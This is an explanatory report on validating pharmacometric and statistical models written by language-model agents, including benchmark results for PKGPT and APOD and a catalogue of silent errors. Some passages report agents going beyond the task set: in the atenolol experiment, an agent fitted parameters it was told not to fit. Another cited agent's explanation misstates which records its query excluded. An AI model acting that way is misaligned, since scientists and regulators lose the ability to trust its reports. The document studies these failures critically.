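# Validating AI-written pharmacometric and statistical models in regulated drug development

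## Pharmacometric and statistical models, and how regulators use them

Pharmacometrics is the branch of pharmacology that uses mathematical models to describe how a drug's concentration and effect change over time and differ between patients. Drug companies fit these models to measurements from clinical trials, then use them to choose doses, plan further trials and support applications to regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the European Medicines Agency (EMA). Using modeling and simulation as evidence for decisions about a drug is called model-informed drug development (MIDD). Statisticians on the same trials write their own programs to test whether the drug works and estimate how often it causes harm. Both groups have recently begun using language models to write some of their code.

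In a typical case, a clinical pharmacologist, the scientist who works out a drug's dosing, has blood concentrations of the drug from several hundred patients and needs a model of the whole group. The pharmacologist asks an agent to build one. An agent is a language model that runs tools in a loop, using the results to decide each next step. It returns code that runs to the end, a table of plausible estimates and plots in which the curves follow the data. The pharmacologist did not write the code and may not be able to read it closely, but has to decide whether the results can go into a submission. This situation is new, and *Pharmacometrics in the Age of Large Language Models* (Tosca, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) found only a handful of studies on language models in pharmacometrics, most of them about code in general-purpose languages.

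### One patient

The simplest useful model treats the body as a single well-mixed compartment. Suppose a patient swallows 100 mg of a drug and absorbs all of it, so the absorbed fraction (F) is 1. Three numbers then determine the drug's plasma concentration over time. Clearance (CL) is the volume of plasma the body clears of drug per unit time, here 5 L/h. The volume of distribution (V) converts the amount of drug in the body into a plasma concentration, and here it is 50 L. V need not match a real volume. The body holds only about 40 L of water, but a drug that binds to tissue can have a V far above that. The absorption rate constant (ka) is 1 per hour.

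The body eliminates drug at a rate of CL × C, where C is the concentration, and contains an amount V × C. The fraction it loses per hour is therefore

ke = CL / V = 5 / 50 = 0.1 per hour,

and the half-life is ln 2 / ke = 0.693 / 0.1 = 6.93 hours. Total exposure is the area under the concentration curve (AUC). All the absorbed drug leaves in the end, and it leaves at the rate CL × C, so adding up CL × C over all time must give back the dose. Hence

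AUC = F × dose / CL = 100 / 5 = 20 mg·h/L.

For the concentration at each moment, drug enters from the gut at a rate that falls off exponentially while the body eliminates a constant fraction of what is there:

dC/dt = (ka × F × dose / V) × e^(−ka·t) − ke × C.

The solution, which the course notes in Dynamics of Living Systems' *Pharmacokinetics* call the Bateman equation, is

C(t) = [F × dose × ka / (V × (ka − ke))] × (e^(−ke·t) − e^(−ka·t)).

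With the numbers above, C(t) = 2.22 × (e^(−0.1t) − e^(−t)) mg/L. The concentration peaks at 1.55 mg/L after ln(ka/ke) / (ka − ke) = 2.56 hours and falls to 0.20 mg/L a day after the dose. Integrating the curve gives 2.22 × (10 − 1) = 20, which matches the AUC above. *Useful Pharmacokinetic Equations* (2013), a formula sheet, gives the same formulas.

If V were 100 L, the half-life would double to 13.9 hours and the peak would drop to 0.85 mg/L, but the AUC would stay at 20. If clearance halved, the AUC would double to 40. So when a drug's benefit and harm follow total exposure, the right dose depends on clearance.

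### Many patients

Patients differ, and a population model describes the differences along with the drug. All patients share one set of equations, while each has individual parameter values from a common distribution. The values for the typical patient are the fixed effects. Between-patient variability usually enters through an exponential:

CL_i = θ × e^(η_i),

where θ is the typical clearance, CL_i is the clearance of patient i, and η_i is that patient's deviation, which follows a normal distribution with mean zero and variance ω². The exponential keeps every clearance above zero. With θ at 5 L/h and ω at 0.3, about two thirds of patients have a clearance between 3.7 and 6.7 L/h, and the same 100 mg gives them an AUC anywhere from 15 to 27. The average AUC across such patients is 20.9, a little above the typical patient's 20, because patients with slow clearance pull the average up. FDA's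 *Population Pharmacokinetics* (2022), the agency's guidance on these analyses, has a warning on exactly this point: predictions for a typical patient are not average predictions.

Some of the variability has a cause that a clinic can measure. A covariate is an observed factor, such as body weight, age, kidney function or a genetic variant, that correlates with exposure. A common way to bring weight (WT, in kilograms) into the example is

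CL_i = 5 × (WT/70)^0.75 × e^(η_i).

The exponent comes from allometry, the study of how body functions scale with size. With this exponent, a 20 kg child has a typical clearance of 1.95 L/h and needs 39 mg to reach the adult exposure of 20 mg·h/L. If the modeler had left the exponent at 1, that one number in the code would have lowered the calculated dose by about a quarter, to 29 mg.

What remains after all this is residual error, the gap between the concentration that the model predicts for a patient and the one the laboratory reports. It takes in assay noise, wrongly recorded sampling times and the model's own faults. The modeler can let it have a constant size, let it grow in proportion to the concentration, or combine the two, as in *Population pharmacokinetics of everolimus in patients with seizures*:

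observed = predicted × (1 + ε1) + ε2,

where ε1 and ε2 are random errors with mean zero.

The population approach dates from the 1970s, and its main practical advantage is that it works with sparse data. A dedicated study of kidney impairment, for example, draws blood many times from each of a small number of volunteers, often after a single dose. A population analysis can instead pool a few samples from each of many patients in ordinary trials. This matters most in children, because researchers want to take as little blood from them as possible.

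### NONMEM and the objective function value

NONMEM, short for Nonlinear Mixed Effects Model, is the long-established program for fitting these models. "Mixed" means that a model includes both fixed and random effects. A group at the University of California, San Francisco, developed the program. Monolix, nlmixr2 and Stan are newer alternatives.

The introductory guide to NONMEM explains that the program has no built-in models. A companion library contains the standard compartment models, and the user supplies the rest in a text file, the control stream, whose blocks each begin with a dollar sign. $DATA and $INPUT name the data file and its columns. $SUBROUTINE picks the compartment model. $PK holds the equations for each patient's parameters, which for the running example would include a line like `CL = THETA(1)*EXP(ETA(1))`. $ERROR relates predictions to observations. Further blocks set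 starting values and choose the fitting method. An agent can now write the code in $PK and $ERROR. A translator checks the file for errors before the run, but according to the guide, the user is responsible for the modeling in those two blocks.

NONMEM looks for the parameter values under which the observed concentrations are most probable. The difficulty is that nobody observes the η values. The likelihood therefore has to average over every value that η could take in each patient, and then multiply across patients:

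L = ∏ ∫ p(y_i | η_i, θ, Σ) × p(η_i | Ω) dη_i.

Here y_i stands for the measurements from patient i, Ω for the between-patient variances and Σ for the residual variances. For nonlinear models the integral has no exact solution. *Frequentist and Bayesian population pharmacometrics* (Cochrane, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a common way to approximate it, called first-order conditional estimation with interaction. The method finds the most probable η for each patient under the current estimates, replaces the model near that point with a linear one, for which the integral can be solved, and then adjusts the estimates to raise L. It repeats these steps until L stops improving.

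The number at the end of the run is the objective function value (OFV), which approximates minus twice the logarithm of L, with constant terms left out. A lower OFV means a better fit. Because of the missing constants, neither a single OFV nor its sign has any meaning. Only differences between fits of the same data can be interpreted, so two OFVs are not comparable if one run leaves out the samples below the assay's detection limit and the next keeps them. NONMEM's help page *MINIMUM VALUE OF OBJ. FUNCTION* notes that the program prints an OFV even when no estimation has taken place, in which case the number reflects only the user's starting values.

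To decide whether a covariate belongs in the model, modelers fit the model with and without it and compare the OFVs. Suppose the OFV is 1,250 without weight and 1,244 with one weight coefficient. If weight had no effect, the difference would roughly follow a chi-square distribution, and a drop of more than 3.84 for one extra parameter would be significant at the 5% level. The drop here is 6, so weight stays in the model. The test is valid only if the smaller model is the larger one with a parameter fixed, usually at zero. Otherwise modelers use criteria such as Akaike's, which adds 2 to the OFV for every parameter because a model with more parameters will nearly always fit the same data better.

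A covariate can also produce a statistically significant drop in OFV without being clinically useful. *Estimates, Confidence Intervals, and Hypothesis Tests*, a chapter of the NONMEM user guide, gives the example of a drug with a clearance of 100 mL/min at 70 kg. If each extra kilogram adds no more than 0.20 mL/min, a 50 kg difference in weight changes clearance by at most 10%, which the chapter treats as clinically unimportant. A confidence interval of 0.10 to 0.15 for that slope excludes zero, so a test would flag weight as significant, but no patient would need a different dose. The chapter recommends confidence intervals over tests partly for this reason. An agent that selects covariates by OFV alone would wrongly keep weight in this model.

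### From trial data to tables

Statisticians finish a trial's statistical analysis plan (SAP) before anyone sees the results by treatment group. The plan specifies the endpoints, the patients included in each analysis, the statistical models and how missing values will be handled. Programmers then implement it in code. Population modelers work from a similar document, and FDA recommends that it state in advance the questions the model will be used to answer and the criteria for classifying a data point as an outlier.

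Programmers first arrange the raw trial records in a standard layout, the Study Data Tabulation Model (SDTM). From that they derive the analysis datasets, which follow the Analysis Data Model (ADaM). Both standards come from the organization CDISC. Deriving the analysis datasets requires judgment. For example, a patient may have three blood pressure readings before the first dose, but the analysis dataset needs one baseline value. The SAP specifies whether to use the last reading or the mean of the three, and every "change from baseline" in the results depends on the programmer following that rule. Further programs use the ADaM datasets to produce the tables, figures and listings for the submission, including the table with the estimated effect of the drug.

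In *Next Generation QC Workflow Optimization*, a 2026 paper from a working group of statistical programmers, Finnemeyer and Phares grade these datasets by how likely a programming mistake is and how much damage it would do. ADSL, the dataset with one row per patient, ranks high on both because its derivations are complex and use several sources, and every safety and efficacy result depends on it. The adverse events dataset needs few derivations, so it ranks low for likelihood. They describe the programs as a mixture of general-purpose macros, templates, code from earlier studies and new code for the current study, all of which changes as data arrive.

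A NONMEM dataset combines doses, concentrations and covariates from the same trial records that statisticians use. The model estimates each patient's drug exposure, which statisticians then relate to benefit and side effects. FDA therefore wants each patient to have the same identifier in the pharmacometric and statistical datasets.

### What depends on the results

Simulations from population models, together with exposure-response data, have led to the approval of dosing regimens that no trial had tested directly. To choose a dose for children, companies can take a model of adult data, scale it for body size and organ maturation (which matters most below the age of two), and simulate the dose that should give the adult exposure. According to a draft EMA guideline, population analyses can make up most of the clinical documentation in some applications, such as dose-finding in children.

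Population model results also appear in the label, the official prescribing information. Hao Zhu, then acting director of FDA's Division of Pharmacometrics, said on FDA's *Guidance Recap Podcast* that they are usually in the clinical pharmacology section, while dosing advice for particular groups is under use in specific populations, or sometimes under dosage or drug interactions. The label generally need not mention that a population model is the source. A doctor who halves a dose for a patient with failing kidneys may therefore have no way of knowing that the advice came from a control stream. The other major decision, whether the trial succeeded, is based on the statisticians' tables.

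The modeler builds the population model, the statistician writes the SAP and is responsible for the trial analysis, the programmer derives the datasets and tables, and a quality reviewer checks the output against the specification. The sponsor, usually the drug company, then submits the work to the regulator. Reviewers there receive the code and data as well as the report, and FDA expects to be able to reproduce every conclusion from them. Reproducing a result confirms that it follows from the submitted code and data, but not that the model is correct. If the exponent on weight is wrong, the agency will reproduce the same wrong dose. The international guideline ICH M15 addresses how much more evidence a regulator wants, which depends on the decision at stake.

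### Three meanings of "validation"

All these people speak of validation, and they do not mean the same thing by it.

Modelers validate a model by comparing it with patient data, checking whether it describes the data and predicts well enough for the question at hand. FDA judges validity for a specific purpose, so a model that is valid for one use may not be valid for another, and it needs fresh validation when its purpose changes. The model in the running example might describe adults very well and still need a check in every relevant age group before anyone used it to simulate a dose for children.

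In an information technology department, validation means documented evidence that a computer system works reliably for its intended use. The evidence comes from tests of single units, tests of the units together, and repeat tests after every change. A company that installs NONMEM, for example, will run problems with known results and file the outcome. Even a validated installation will fit a wrong model if the control stream is wrong.

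Statistical programmers use "validation" more narrowly, to mean checking that a program correctly analyzes one study's data, whether or not it would work for another study. They usually do this by double programming, in which a second programmer writes the same analysis from the statistical analysis plan and compares the outputs. Double programming is a form of verification, which means checking that code does what its author intended.

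ICH E6(R3), the international guideline on good clinical practice, covers computerized systems and statistical programming in separate sections. Finnemeyer and Phares find the two hard to separate in practice because statistical programs "blur the lines between software and statistical analysis". The same is true of a NONMEM control stream written by an AI agent. The accompanying plots are relevant to model validation, and the company's installation file is evidence that NONMEM itself works, but neither establishes that the equations in $PK are the ones the pharmacologist asked for.

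## How language models write, run and revise a model

An agent turns a table of blood concentrations into a finished control stream by writing a model, then repeatedly running the fitting program, reading the output and changing the model. The first people to try language models in pharmacometrics typed a request for code, then had to run and repair the code themselves.

Shin, Yu and colleagues (2024) ran one of these early tests on ChatGPT 4.0 and Gemini Ultra 1.0 in *Evaluation of ChatGPT and Gemini large language models for pharmacometrics with NONMEM*. They asked in lay language for code for two models, one of a drug taken by mouth and a harder one with two parallel absorption processes, and two NONMEM experts reviewed the answers. Both language models produced recognizable control streams, but with structural and syntax errors that a person had to correct before the code would run cleanly.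 The output changed from one attempt to the next, and adjusting the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each word, made little difference.

Since then language models have become much better at code, and developers have connected them to fitting programs, so that error messages go straight back to the language model that wrote the code. In *APOD*, Ferrara, Soucail and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 write candidate models for Monolix, and only about 1% failed to run, partly because their system supplies a template for the file. With the strongest language models, the main worry is now code that runs but contains the wrong equation.

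### One turn of the loop

APOD, the system in that paper, connects a language model to Monolix. *PKGPT*, by Kwack, Kong and colleagues (2026), describes a system that connects Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash to NONMEM and follows much the same steps.

The pharmacologist supplies a table of doses, times and concentrations. PKGPT identifies the columns, picks out possible covariates and measures how concentrations fall after the peak. If a drug stays in one compartment, its concentration falls in a straight line on a logarithmic scale. If it also moves slowly into tissue and back, the line is steep at first and then flattens, so the model needs a second compartment. PKGPT favors the simpler model, recommending a second compartment only when the early slope is at least three times the late slope and two statistical criteria also hold. Patient records stay on the user's computer. PKGPT sends the language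 model summary statistics for each variable, and APOD sends only variable names, units and a few averages.

The language model then proposes the number of compartments, how the drug enters and leaves, and which parameters vary between patients. APOD's user writes one sentence, such as a request to model an unnamed chemotherapy drug after an infusion. The user also has to specify the residual-error model, which APOD does not search for.

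Writing the code is now the easy part. PKGPT's prompts contain a checklist of NONMEM's requirements, and the language model writes the whole control stream. In APOD, the language model fills in a template in Mlxtran, Monolix's language, and can write any equations. Users can read the code afterwards, but neither loop pauses for them to do so.

The language model writes the file, but NONMEM or Monolix estimates the parameters, just as if a person had written it. The numbers in the final table therefore follow from the code, even if the code is wrong.

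The agent needs to get the OFV, the parameter estimates and their standard errors, any warnings, and the shrinkage from the output. Shrinkage measures how far the individual η values move toward zero because the data hold too little information about each patient. At 100%, the data provide no information about how patients differ in that parameter. PKGPT has the language model read the output file and uses a text search if that fails. Language models read these files fairly well. In *Leveraging large language models in pharmacometrics*, Cha, Choe and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 44 NONMEM output files, and it drew the right model diagram for 40 of them at the first prompt and for the other four after one more. APOD's language model also receives numerical summaries of the residuals and of how well simulated data reproduce the spread of the observed data, which a modeler would check with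 plots.

Revision follows from those diagnostics. In one PKGPT run on tobramycin, an antibiotic, the output showed 100% shrinkage for two parameters. The agent removed the random effects on both, dropped the correlations between those that remained, and got its best fit. PKGPT goes through five phases in a fixed order:

1. Establish a base model that runs.
2. Check the residuals for signs of a wrong structure.
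3. Simplify the model if it seems to overfit.
4. Settle which parameters vary between patients.
5. Test covariates.

A run can never return to an earlier phase. Kwack and colleagues made the order one-way because, during development, phases two and three kept triggering each other until the run used up its budget. The drawback is that a bad start in phase one stays in the model.

Systems differ in how they decide when to stop revising a model. PKGPT scores each model from 0 to 100, with 30% of the weight on convergence, 25% on shrinkage, 20% on stability, 15% on the precision of the estimates and 10% on whether the model's complexity suits the data. It can stop at a score of 65 if the fit converged and shows no severe sign of overfitting. APOD runs for up to ten rounds, and the language model decides whether another is worthwhile. When the revisions end, the pharmacologist receives the final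 model and a record of the steps that led to it, and usually no one has to make a judgment before then.

### PKGPT against a human expert

Kwack and colleagues ran PKGPT three times on each of three public datasets, one each for the blood thinner warfarin, the asthma drug theophylline and the antibiotic tobramycin. A human expert modeled the same data in the same version of NONMEM without seeing PKGPT's results. Each PKGPT run took 20 to 40 minutes, while an expert would need days or weeks. The OFVs were as follows.

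| Dataset | Human expert | PKGPT run 1 | PKGPT run 2 | PKGPT run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warfarin | 294 | 484 | 1,209 | 1,621 |
| Theophylline | 133 | 166 | 180 | 898 |
| Tobramycin | 173 | 162 | 208 | 178 |

The paper's main comparison uses run 1 in each case, which was the best run by PKGPT's own score. A user who ran the system once would have had a good chance of getting a much worse result.

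For warfarin, PKGPT and the expert both chose one compartment and estimated nearly the same clearance (0.133 and 0.135 L/h). The expert also scaled clearance and volume by body weight and included a 0.8-hour delay before absorption begins, but PKGPT did neither. Without the delay, a model can fit a late rise in concentration only by slowing absorption, and PKGPT's absorption rate constant (ka) was 0.545 per hour, compared with the expert's 1.15. The peak concentration calculated from these estimates occurs at 6.4 hours in PKGPT's model and 4.5 hours in the expert's. In runs 2 and 3 the random effects collapsed, with shrinkage of 99% and 100%, although PKGPT is supposed to simplify any model with shrinkage above 95%.

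The theophylline result looks better in the abstract than in the full table. The abstract gives PKGPT's estimates of ka (1.59 against the expert's 1.46 per hour) and clearance (0.0399 against 0.0404 L/h/kg), which are close to the expert's. The table also gives the volume, which PKGPT estimated at 1.29 L/kg and the expert at 0.465, so PKGPT's model implies a half-life of about 22 hours and the expert's about 8. Run 3 produced a clearance 60 times too high because its starting values were poor and the one-way phases prevented it from correcting them. In all three runs, NONMEM failed to complete the covariance step, which calculates the standard errors.

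Tobramycin is the most instructive case because PKGPT achieved the lower OFV. Both models have two compartments, but PKGPT estimated the peripheral volume at 149 L and the expert at 13.2 L. Tobramycin stays mostly in the fluid outside cells, so about 10 to 15 L is plausible. The patients probably gave too few samples while the drug was spreading into tissue, which leaves the peripheral volume poorly determined, and NONMEM could change it together with the flow between compartments without worsening the fit. The published estimates give a terminal half-life of about 97 hours for PKGPT's model and 5 hours for the expert's. None of the five parts of PKGPT's score measures physiological plausibility, so changing their weights would not have caught the error. The other two runs did not find a second compartment.

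PKGPT found no covariates in any dataset. For tobramycin, it tested body weight and creatinine clearance, a measure of kidney function, but neither lowered the OFV by the required 3.84. The expert's model includes both. In that model, a patient with half the median creatinine clearance eliminates tobramycin about 15% more slowly, which gives about 18% more exposure from the same dose. Dosing based on PKGPT's model would still give that patient the standard dose.

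Kwack and colleagues propose that an expert must review a model if the covariance step fails, an estimate is physiologically implausible, repeated runs disagree on the structure, or the agent misses a covariate on a checklist for the drug. All three of their best models would meet at least one of these conditions, assuming the warfarin checklist includes weight.

### An overfitting check that depends on the units

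PKGPT also treats a very low OFV as a sign of overfitting. The paper gives this rule in two forms, neither of which is sound. An OFV below −50 sends a model to phase three for simplification, and a *change* in OFV below −50 lowers its score.

The trouble with the absolute form is that the OFV depends on the units of the data. NONMEM works with probability densities, and a density is a probability per unit of concentration. Suppose someone converts the concentrations from mg/L to µg/L. Every value becomes 1,000 times larger and the density at each one 1,000 times smaller. The OFV, as minus twice the log-likelihood, therefore rises by

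2 × ln(1,000) = 13.82 per observation,

although the fit is exactly the same. Take a study with 120 observations and an OFV of 500 in µg/L. In mg/L the OFV would be 500 − 120 × 13.82 = −1,158, and PKGPT would send a perfectly good model for simplification. The damage might be limited, since a model can leave phase three again if its shrinkage is under 90%. The opposite mistake is worse. With concentrations in small units, every OFV is high, and a badly overfitted model may never come near −50.

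Comparing two OFVs on the same data removes the dependence on units, but the rule then penalizes real improvements. The expert's warfarin model had an OFV 190 points lower than PKGPT's. If PKGPT had found the absorption delay and the effect of weight in a single step, the rule would have penalized that drop.

None of the nine runs ended with an OFV below 160, so these datasets did not test the absolute rule. A stronger language model would not remove the problem, because Kwack and colleagues wrote the rule into the system around it. Anyone who relies on an agent's quality score therefore has to check the score's formula as well as the model.

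### APOD on data with a known answer

Nobody knows the true model for real patients, so Ferrara and colleagues first tested APOD on 15 simulated datasets, ten of drug concentrations and five of tumor growth. Each drug dataset had 60 virtual patients in three dose groups, with 8 to 11 samples per patient. APOD ran ten times on each dataset and found the true structure in 96% of runs, but the exact set of parameters that vary between patients in only 70%. Identifying these parameters matters for dosing because variability between patients determines how many people a given dose would leave above or below the target exposure.

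Ferrara and colleagues gave APOD two advantages that it would not have with real data. They adjusted the simulated datasets until Monolix could recover the true parameters when it started from those values, and they supplied the correct residual-error model.

The comparison tool was mlxModelFinder, which uses no language model and searches a fixed library of structures. It found the true structure in 92% of runs and the exact set of varying parameters in 68%, so its accuracy was similar to APOD's. APOD was faster, typically fitting 10 candidate models in 4 minutes, while mlxModelFinder fitted 62 in 57 minutes. Fitting fewer models also lowers the risk of selecting one by chance. *Evaluation of automatic model development tools pyDarwin and Pharmpy* (2026) reports that two other tools that search fixed libraries cannot identify saturable clearance, in which the body's capacity to eliminate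 a drug levels off at high concentrations. The selected structure also depended on the tool, so disagreement between runs is not unique to language models.

APOD had the right structure after the first round in 101 of 150 runs, and revision in later rounds corrected 44 of the other 49. Since 144 runs ended with the right structure, one run must have had it after the first round and lost it in revision.

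To measure how much the language model's reasoning contributed, Ferrara and colleagues removed most of the diagnostics and had the system keep whichever model had the lowest value of one fit criterion. Claude still proposed the candidates. Recovery of the structure fell from 96% to 88%, recovery of the varying parameters fell from 70% to 59%, and runs took more than twice as long. This version ran only five times per dataset. It did better than the full APOD for an oral drug with two compartments, finding the right set of varying parameters in 80% of runs compared with 10%.

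Ferrara and colleagues put seven language models through the same loop with the same prompts. The choice of model mattered far more than the reasoning step.

| Language model | True structure | Exact set of varying parameters | Candidates Monolix could not fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96% | 70% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 60% | 4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 72% | 59% | 28% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 67% | 53% | 1% |
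| GPT-OSS 20B | 40% | 34% | 75% |
| Qwen3 8B | 17% | 17% | 32% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 16% | 14% | 58% |

The last three are small models that ran on a laptop, which a company might want if its data must stay on site. Most of their failures came from invalid code. GPT-5.6 Sol also did poorly, although nearly all its code ran. It usually accepted a model after trying five candidates. On two of the datasets with saturable elimination, it stopped after three or four and never found the correct structure.

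Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all since released stronger models than those in the table, and PKGPT's Gemini 3.0 Flash was already a fast, inexpensive model when Kwack and colleagues chose it. Current systems would very likely do better on these tests, but how much better is unknown because neither group has published a rerun with the newest models.

### APOD on real patients and mice

On real data, Ferrara and colleagues could only check whether APOD's models agreed with published ones and predicted data from new subjects. For the cancer drug docetaxel, with 34 patients and 500 measurements, APOD chose a three-compartment model, as the published analysis had. When Ferrara and colleagues repeated the search on 24 of the patients, the resulting model also described the other ten.

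In mice with untreated breast tumors, APOD arrived at a variant of the Gompertz law, in which growth slows as the tumor approaches a maximum size. The model fit well and estimated a maximum of about 1,710 mm³. Earlier in 2026, some of the same researchers had called a maximum of 1,900 mm³ biologically implausible, because 10,000 mm³ is typical. They presented that work, *Automating Tumor Dynamics model discovery with Large Language Models*, by Soucail, Ferrara and colleagues, at the annual meeting of the Population Approach Group in Europe (PAGE). The later APOD paper reports its even lower estimate without comment.

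The most ambitious test concerned lutetium-177 DOTATATE, a radioactive drug for neuroendocrine tumors that can lower the platelet count. From one sentence and data on 44 patients, APOD built a system of seven equations based on a known model of blood-cell loss under chemotherapy. Ferrara and colleagues applied it to 19 later patients at the same hospital, using only the platelet counts from the first treatment cycle, usually three per patient, to forecast each patient's lowest count. The average error was 17 billion platelets per liter, against a typical lowest count of 137 billion. The forecasts correctly identified 11 of the 12 patients who developed a low count and 5 of the 7 who did not. No patient in either group had a severe drop, so how well the model predicts one is unknown.

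A pharmacologist should look closely at two features of the equations. The model uses a single rate constant for both the disappearance of the drug and the maturation of platelets, though these processes have no obvious reason to run at the same speed. It also includes a feedback term meant to speed up platelet production when the count falls, but the estimated exponent is so small that production rises by only 2% at half the normal count. Good forecasts under the standard schedule do not show whether these choices are right. The choices matter more when the model simulates schedules that nobody received. Ferrara and colleagues ran such a simulation to estimate that halving the later doses would cut one patient's risk of a low count from 94% to 59%, and they had no observations to compare with that estimate.

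APOD ignores covariates altogether, so it cannot predict anything for a patient who has not yet started treatment beyond the population's typical range.

### Other systems from 2026

An earlier version of APOD shows how much the language model's background knowledge can affect the result. Ferrara, Soucail and colleagues presented it at the same PAGE meeting in *Large-Language-Model–Guided Discovery of Population Pharmacokinetic Structural Models*. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it found 7 of 10 simulated structures. With Claude Opus 4.5 and fuller diagnostics, it resolved two of the three failures. In the third, a simulation based on paclitaxel, the agent confidently ruled out saturable elimination, which was part of the true model. The data were too weak to reveal it. On irinotecan, another cancer drug, the agent chose one compartment where the published model has three, and it produced the published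 model only when the prompt named the drug. This may be legitimate use of prior knowledge, like the human expert's use of it with warfarin, or it may be recall of a published answer, in which case the data did little to confirm it.

The same system did better than the published modeling of warfarin. It replaced simple absorption with a chain of compartments that delays the drug's entry, and the fit criterion improved by 200 points. PKGPT missed this delay in the same drug, but an agent can find it with the right prompts and diagnostics.

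Berrah and Woillard, in *Toward Autonomous Pharmacometrics*, used two language models that run offline, one to plan and one to write code. On simulated data for the transplant drug tacrolimus, with 50 virtual patients, their system found the true model structure after six rounds. It also correctly rejected sex as a covariate, which they had assigned at random and given no effect. The code still crashed at times, and their own fitting engine took two hours to fit theophylline data that Monolix fits in a minute.

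*A hierarchical memory architecture overcomes context limits in long-horizon multi-agent computational modeling* (Tewari and Kimko, 2026) describes a system built at AstraZeneca in which one agent supervises others that fit models, write equations, prepare reports or review code. On 20 simulated datasets that linked a drug's concentration to its effect, the agents identified the right structure every time. GitHub Copilot, a general coding assistant, did so for 14 and needed nine rounds of human help. The agents recovered every parameter to within 10% on 14 of 20 deliberately difficult concentration curves, and Copilot did so on 4.

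Tewari and Kimko then reran the 11 hardest structure problems using three language models, including Claude Opus 4.8, to write the code, and all three got every structure right. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, however, one estimate of a drug's maximum effect was off by more than 140,000%, an error that a test scoring only the structure would have missed.

Tewari and Kimko also switched off parts of the system to see what would go wrong. In one experiment, the agents had to reproduce a published model of the heart drug atenolol by simulation alone, without fitting any parameters. With the task list disabled, an agent wrote a script that fitted the parameters anyway. Its curves matched the data better than those of any other version in the experiment, but Tewari and Kimko rightly counted it as a failure because the agent had not done the task they set.

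### Tools on sale

Companies that sell pharmacometric software have begun to connect it to coding assistants. In August 2026, Certara (2026) released a connector between its Phoenix fitting engine and assistants such as Claude, Cursor and Codex. A modeler can ask the assistant to identify the columns in a dataset, fit a model and judge whether it converged, produce diagnostic plots, or translate old model code into Phoenix's language. For translations, the software checks that the new code compiles and fits before returning it, but this does not establish that the old and new code describe the same model.

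Other vendors focus on different parts of the work. Stolbov, Zhudenkov and Sokolov presented the Simurg platform at PAGE (*Simurg ecosystem*). It includes an assistant that runs locally and is meant for pharmacometricians with no background in software development. The consultancy MetrumRG is building language models into its own modeling platform and ran a workshop on them at the same meeting. Delineate, described in *Automating literature based workflows with Delineate* (2026), extracts models from published papers and rebuilds them as working code.

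Vendors agree that responsibility stays with the modeler. Certara states that no tool decides whether a model is scientifically sound, and Simulations Plus' *The Scientist, Amplified* asks drug developers whether they can stake a regulatory submission on an agent. Certara also described a demonstration in which an assistant, given one instruction, produced a complete population analysis, a report in the format EMA recommends and a quality-control package for a colleague to use. The same assistant therefore wrote both the analysis and the materials for checking it.

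Certara supports the quality of the models mainly by comparing its assistant's work with a published analysis of a well-known dataset. The assistant built its model in the usual order, with simulation-based checks along the way, and reached a clearly better objective function than the published model. PKGPT's tobramycin model, with its 149 L peripheral volume, also had a better objective function than the expert's.

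## Errors that run without a warning

A pharmacologist could spot the fault in PKGPT's tobramycin model from its absurd peripheral volume, but many mistakes don't produce an obviously wrong value. A silent error is a mistake in code that runs to the end, raises no warning and gives a plausible but wrong result.

Silent errors may be the most common way for data-analysis agents to fail. *Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) audited DS-STAR, an agent that repeatedly checks its own work, on 1,054 tasks from three public benchmarks. DS-STAR scored zero on 580 tasks, and in 405 of those (70%) it returned a normal-looking answer. One task asked for two top-five rankings side by side, but the agent joined every row of one to every row of the other and returned a tidy table of 25 rows. DS-STAR ran on a fast, inexpensive language model, so a stronger one would probably fail less often.

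Pharmacometrics has no comparable count. According to Tosca and colleagues, studies of language models in the field mostly assess syntax, task completion, reproducibility and error handling. A control stream with the wrong exponent on weight could pass all four checks.

The stage at which a silent error enters the work largely determines which check could reveal it, so it helps to sort these errors by stage.

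### Reading the specification

An agent has to turn written instructions into choices about patients, dates and definitions. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that selects patients by visit date when it should have used the date of diagnosis. The patients are real and the dates are valid, so the resulting table looks normal. In another example, the agent writes in its explanation that it left out certain records, but its query includes them. Someone who checked only the explanation against the plan would find nothing wrong.

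Software has trouble catching this kind of mistake. Yan and colleagues built a system that checks each data operation against recorded facts about the data. If a country column contains only "USA" and "Canada", for example, the system rejects a filter for "United States". Errors in transforming the data appeared in 3.7% of its delivered answers, compared with 12.4% for DS-STAR. Errors in choosing the data were only slightly less common, at 15.6% compared with 17.6%. A program can check whether a value exists in a table, but it can't determine from the table which patients the question was about.

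### Preparing the data

Unit errors are an old problem. Suppose an agent pools two studies of the drug in the running example, one reported in mg/L and the other in µmol/L, and reads both as mg/L. For this drug, 1 mg/L equals 2.5 µmol/L, so concentrations in the second study look 2.5 times too high and clearance comes out at 2 L/h instead of 5. If the second study enrolled patients with kidney impairment, impairment will appear to cut clearance by 60%, with a large drop in OFV to support it. The label might then recommend 40 mg for these patients instead of 100 mg. If impairment has no effect on this drug, their AUC would be 8 mg·h/L instead of 20. The main clue is that the estimated volume of distribution also falls by 60%, which kidney impairment would not normally cause.

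Concentrations below the assay's limit cause subtler errors. Modelers often delete them when they are few. *Pharmacokinetics and pharmacodynamics of intravenous delafloxacin in healthy subjects* deleted them because they made up less than 10% of the data. But this rule doesn't account for when the low samples were taken. The running example has 12 samples per patient over 24 hours, about 30% variability in clearance, and an assay limit of 0.25 mg/L. The typical patient is at 0.20 mg/L at 24 hours, and 63% of patients are below the limit, up from 25% at 18 hours. Only about 7% of all samples are below the limit, so an agent that follows the rule will delete them, and nearly all the remaining 24-hour samples will come from patients who clear the drug slowly. The other samples from each patient would limit the error here, but in a trial with only one or two late samples per patient, the model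 would underestimate clearance.

Replacing low values with a small number distorts the data in a different way. In *Residual Error Coding in NONMEM Can Mislead Diagnostic Residuals*, Simon and von Fabeck (2026) simulated a drug with the same dose, clearance, volume and absorption rate as the running example, and set every concentration below 0.001 mg/L to that value. In one of their datasets, the random error has a constant standard deviation of 0.5 mg/L, so about a third of a typical patient's readings at 24 hours would otherwise be negative. Raising those readings to 0.001 mg/L increases the average from 0.20 to 0.32 mg/L, which makes the drug appear to leave the body more slowly than it does.

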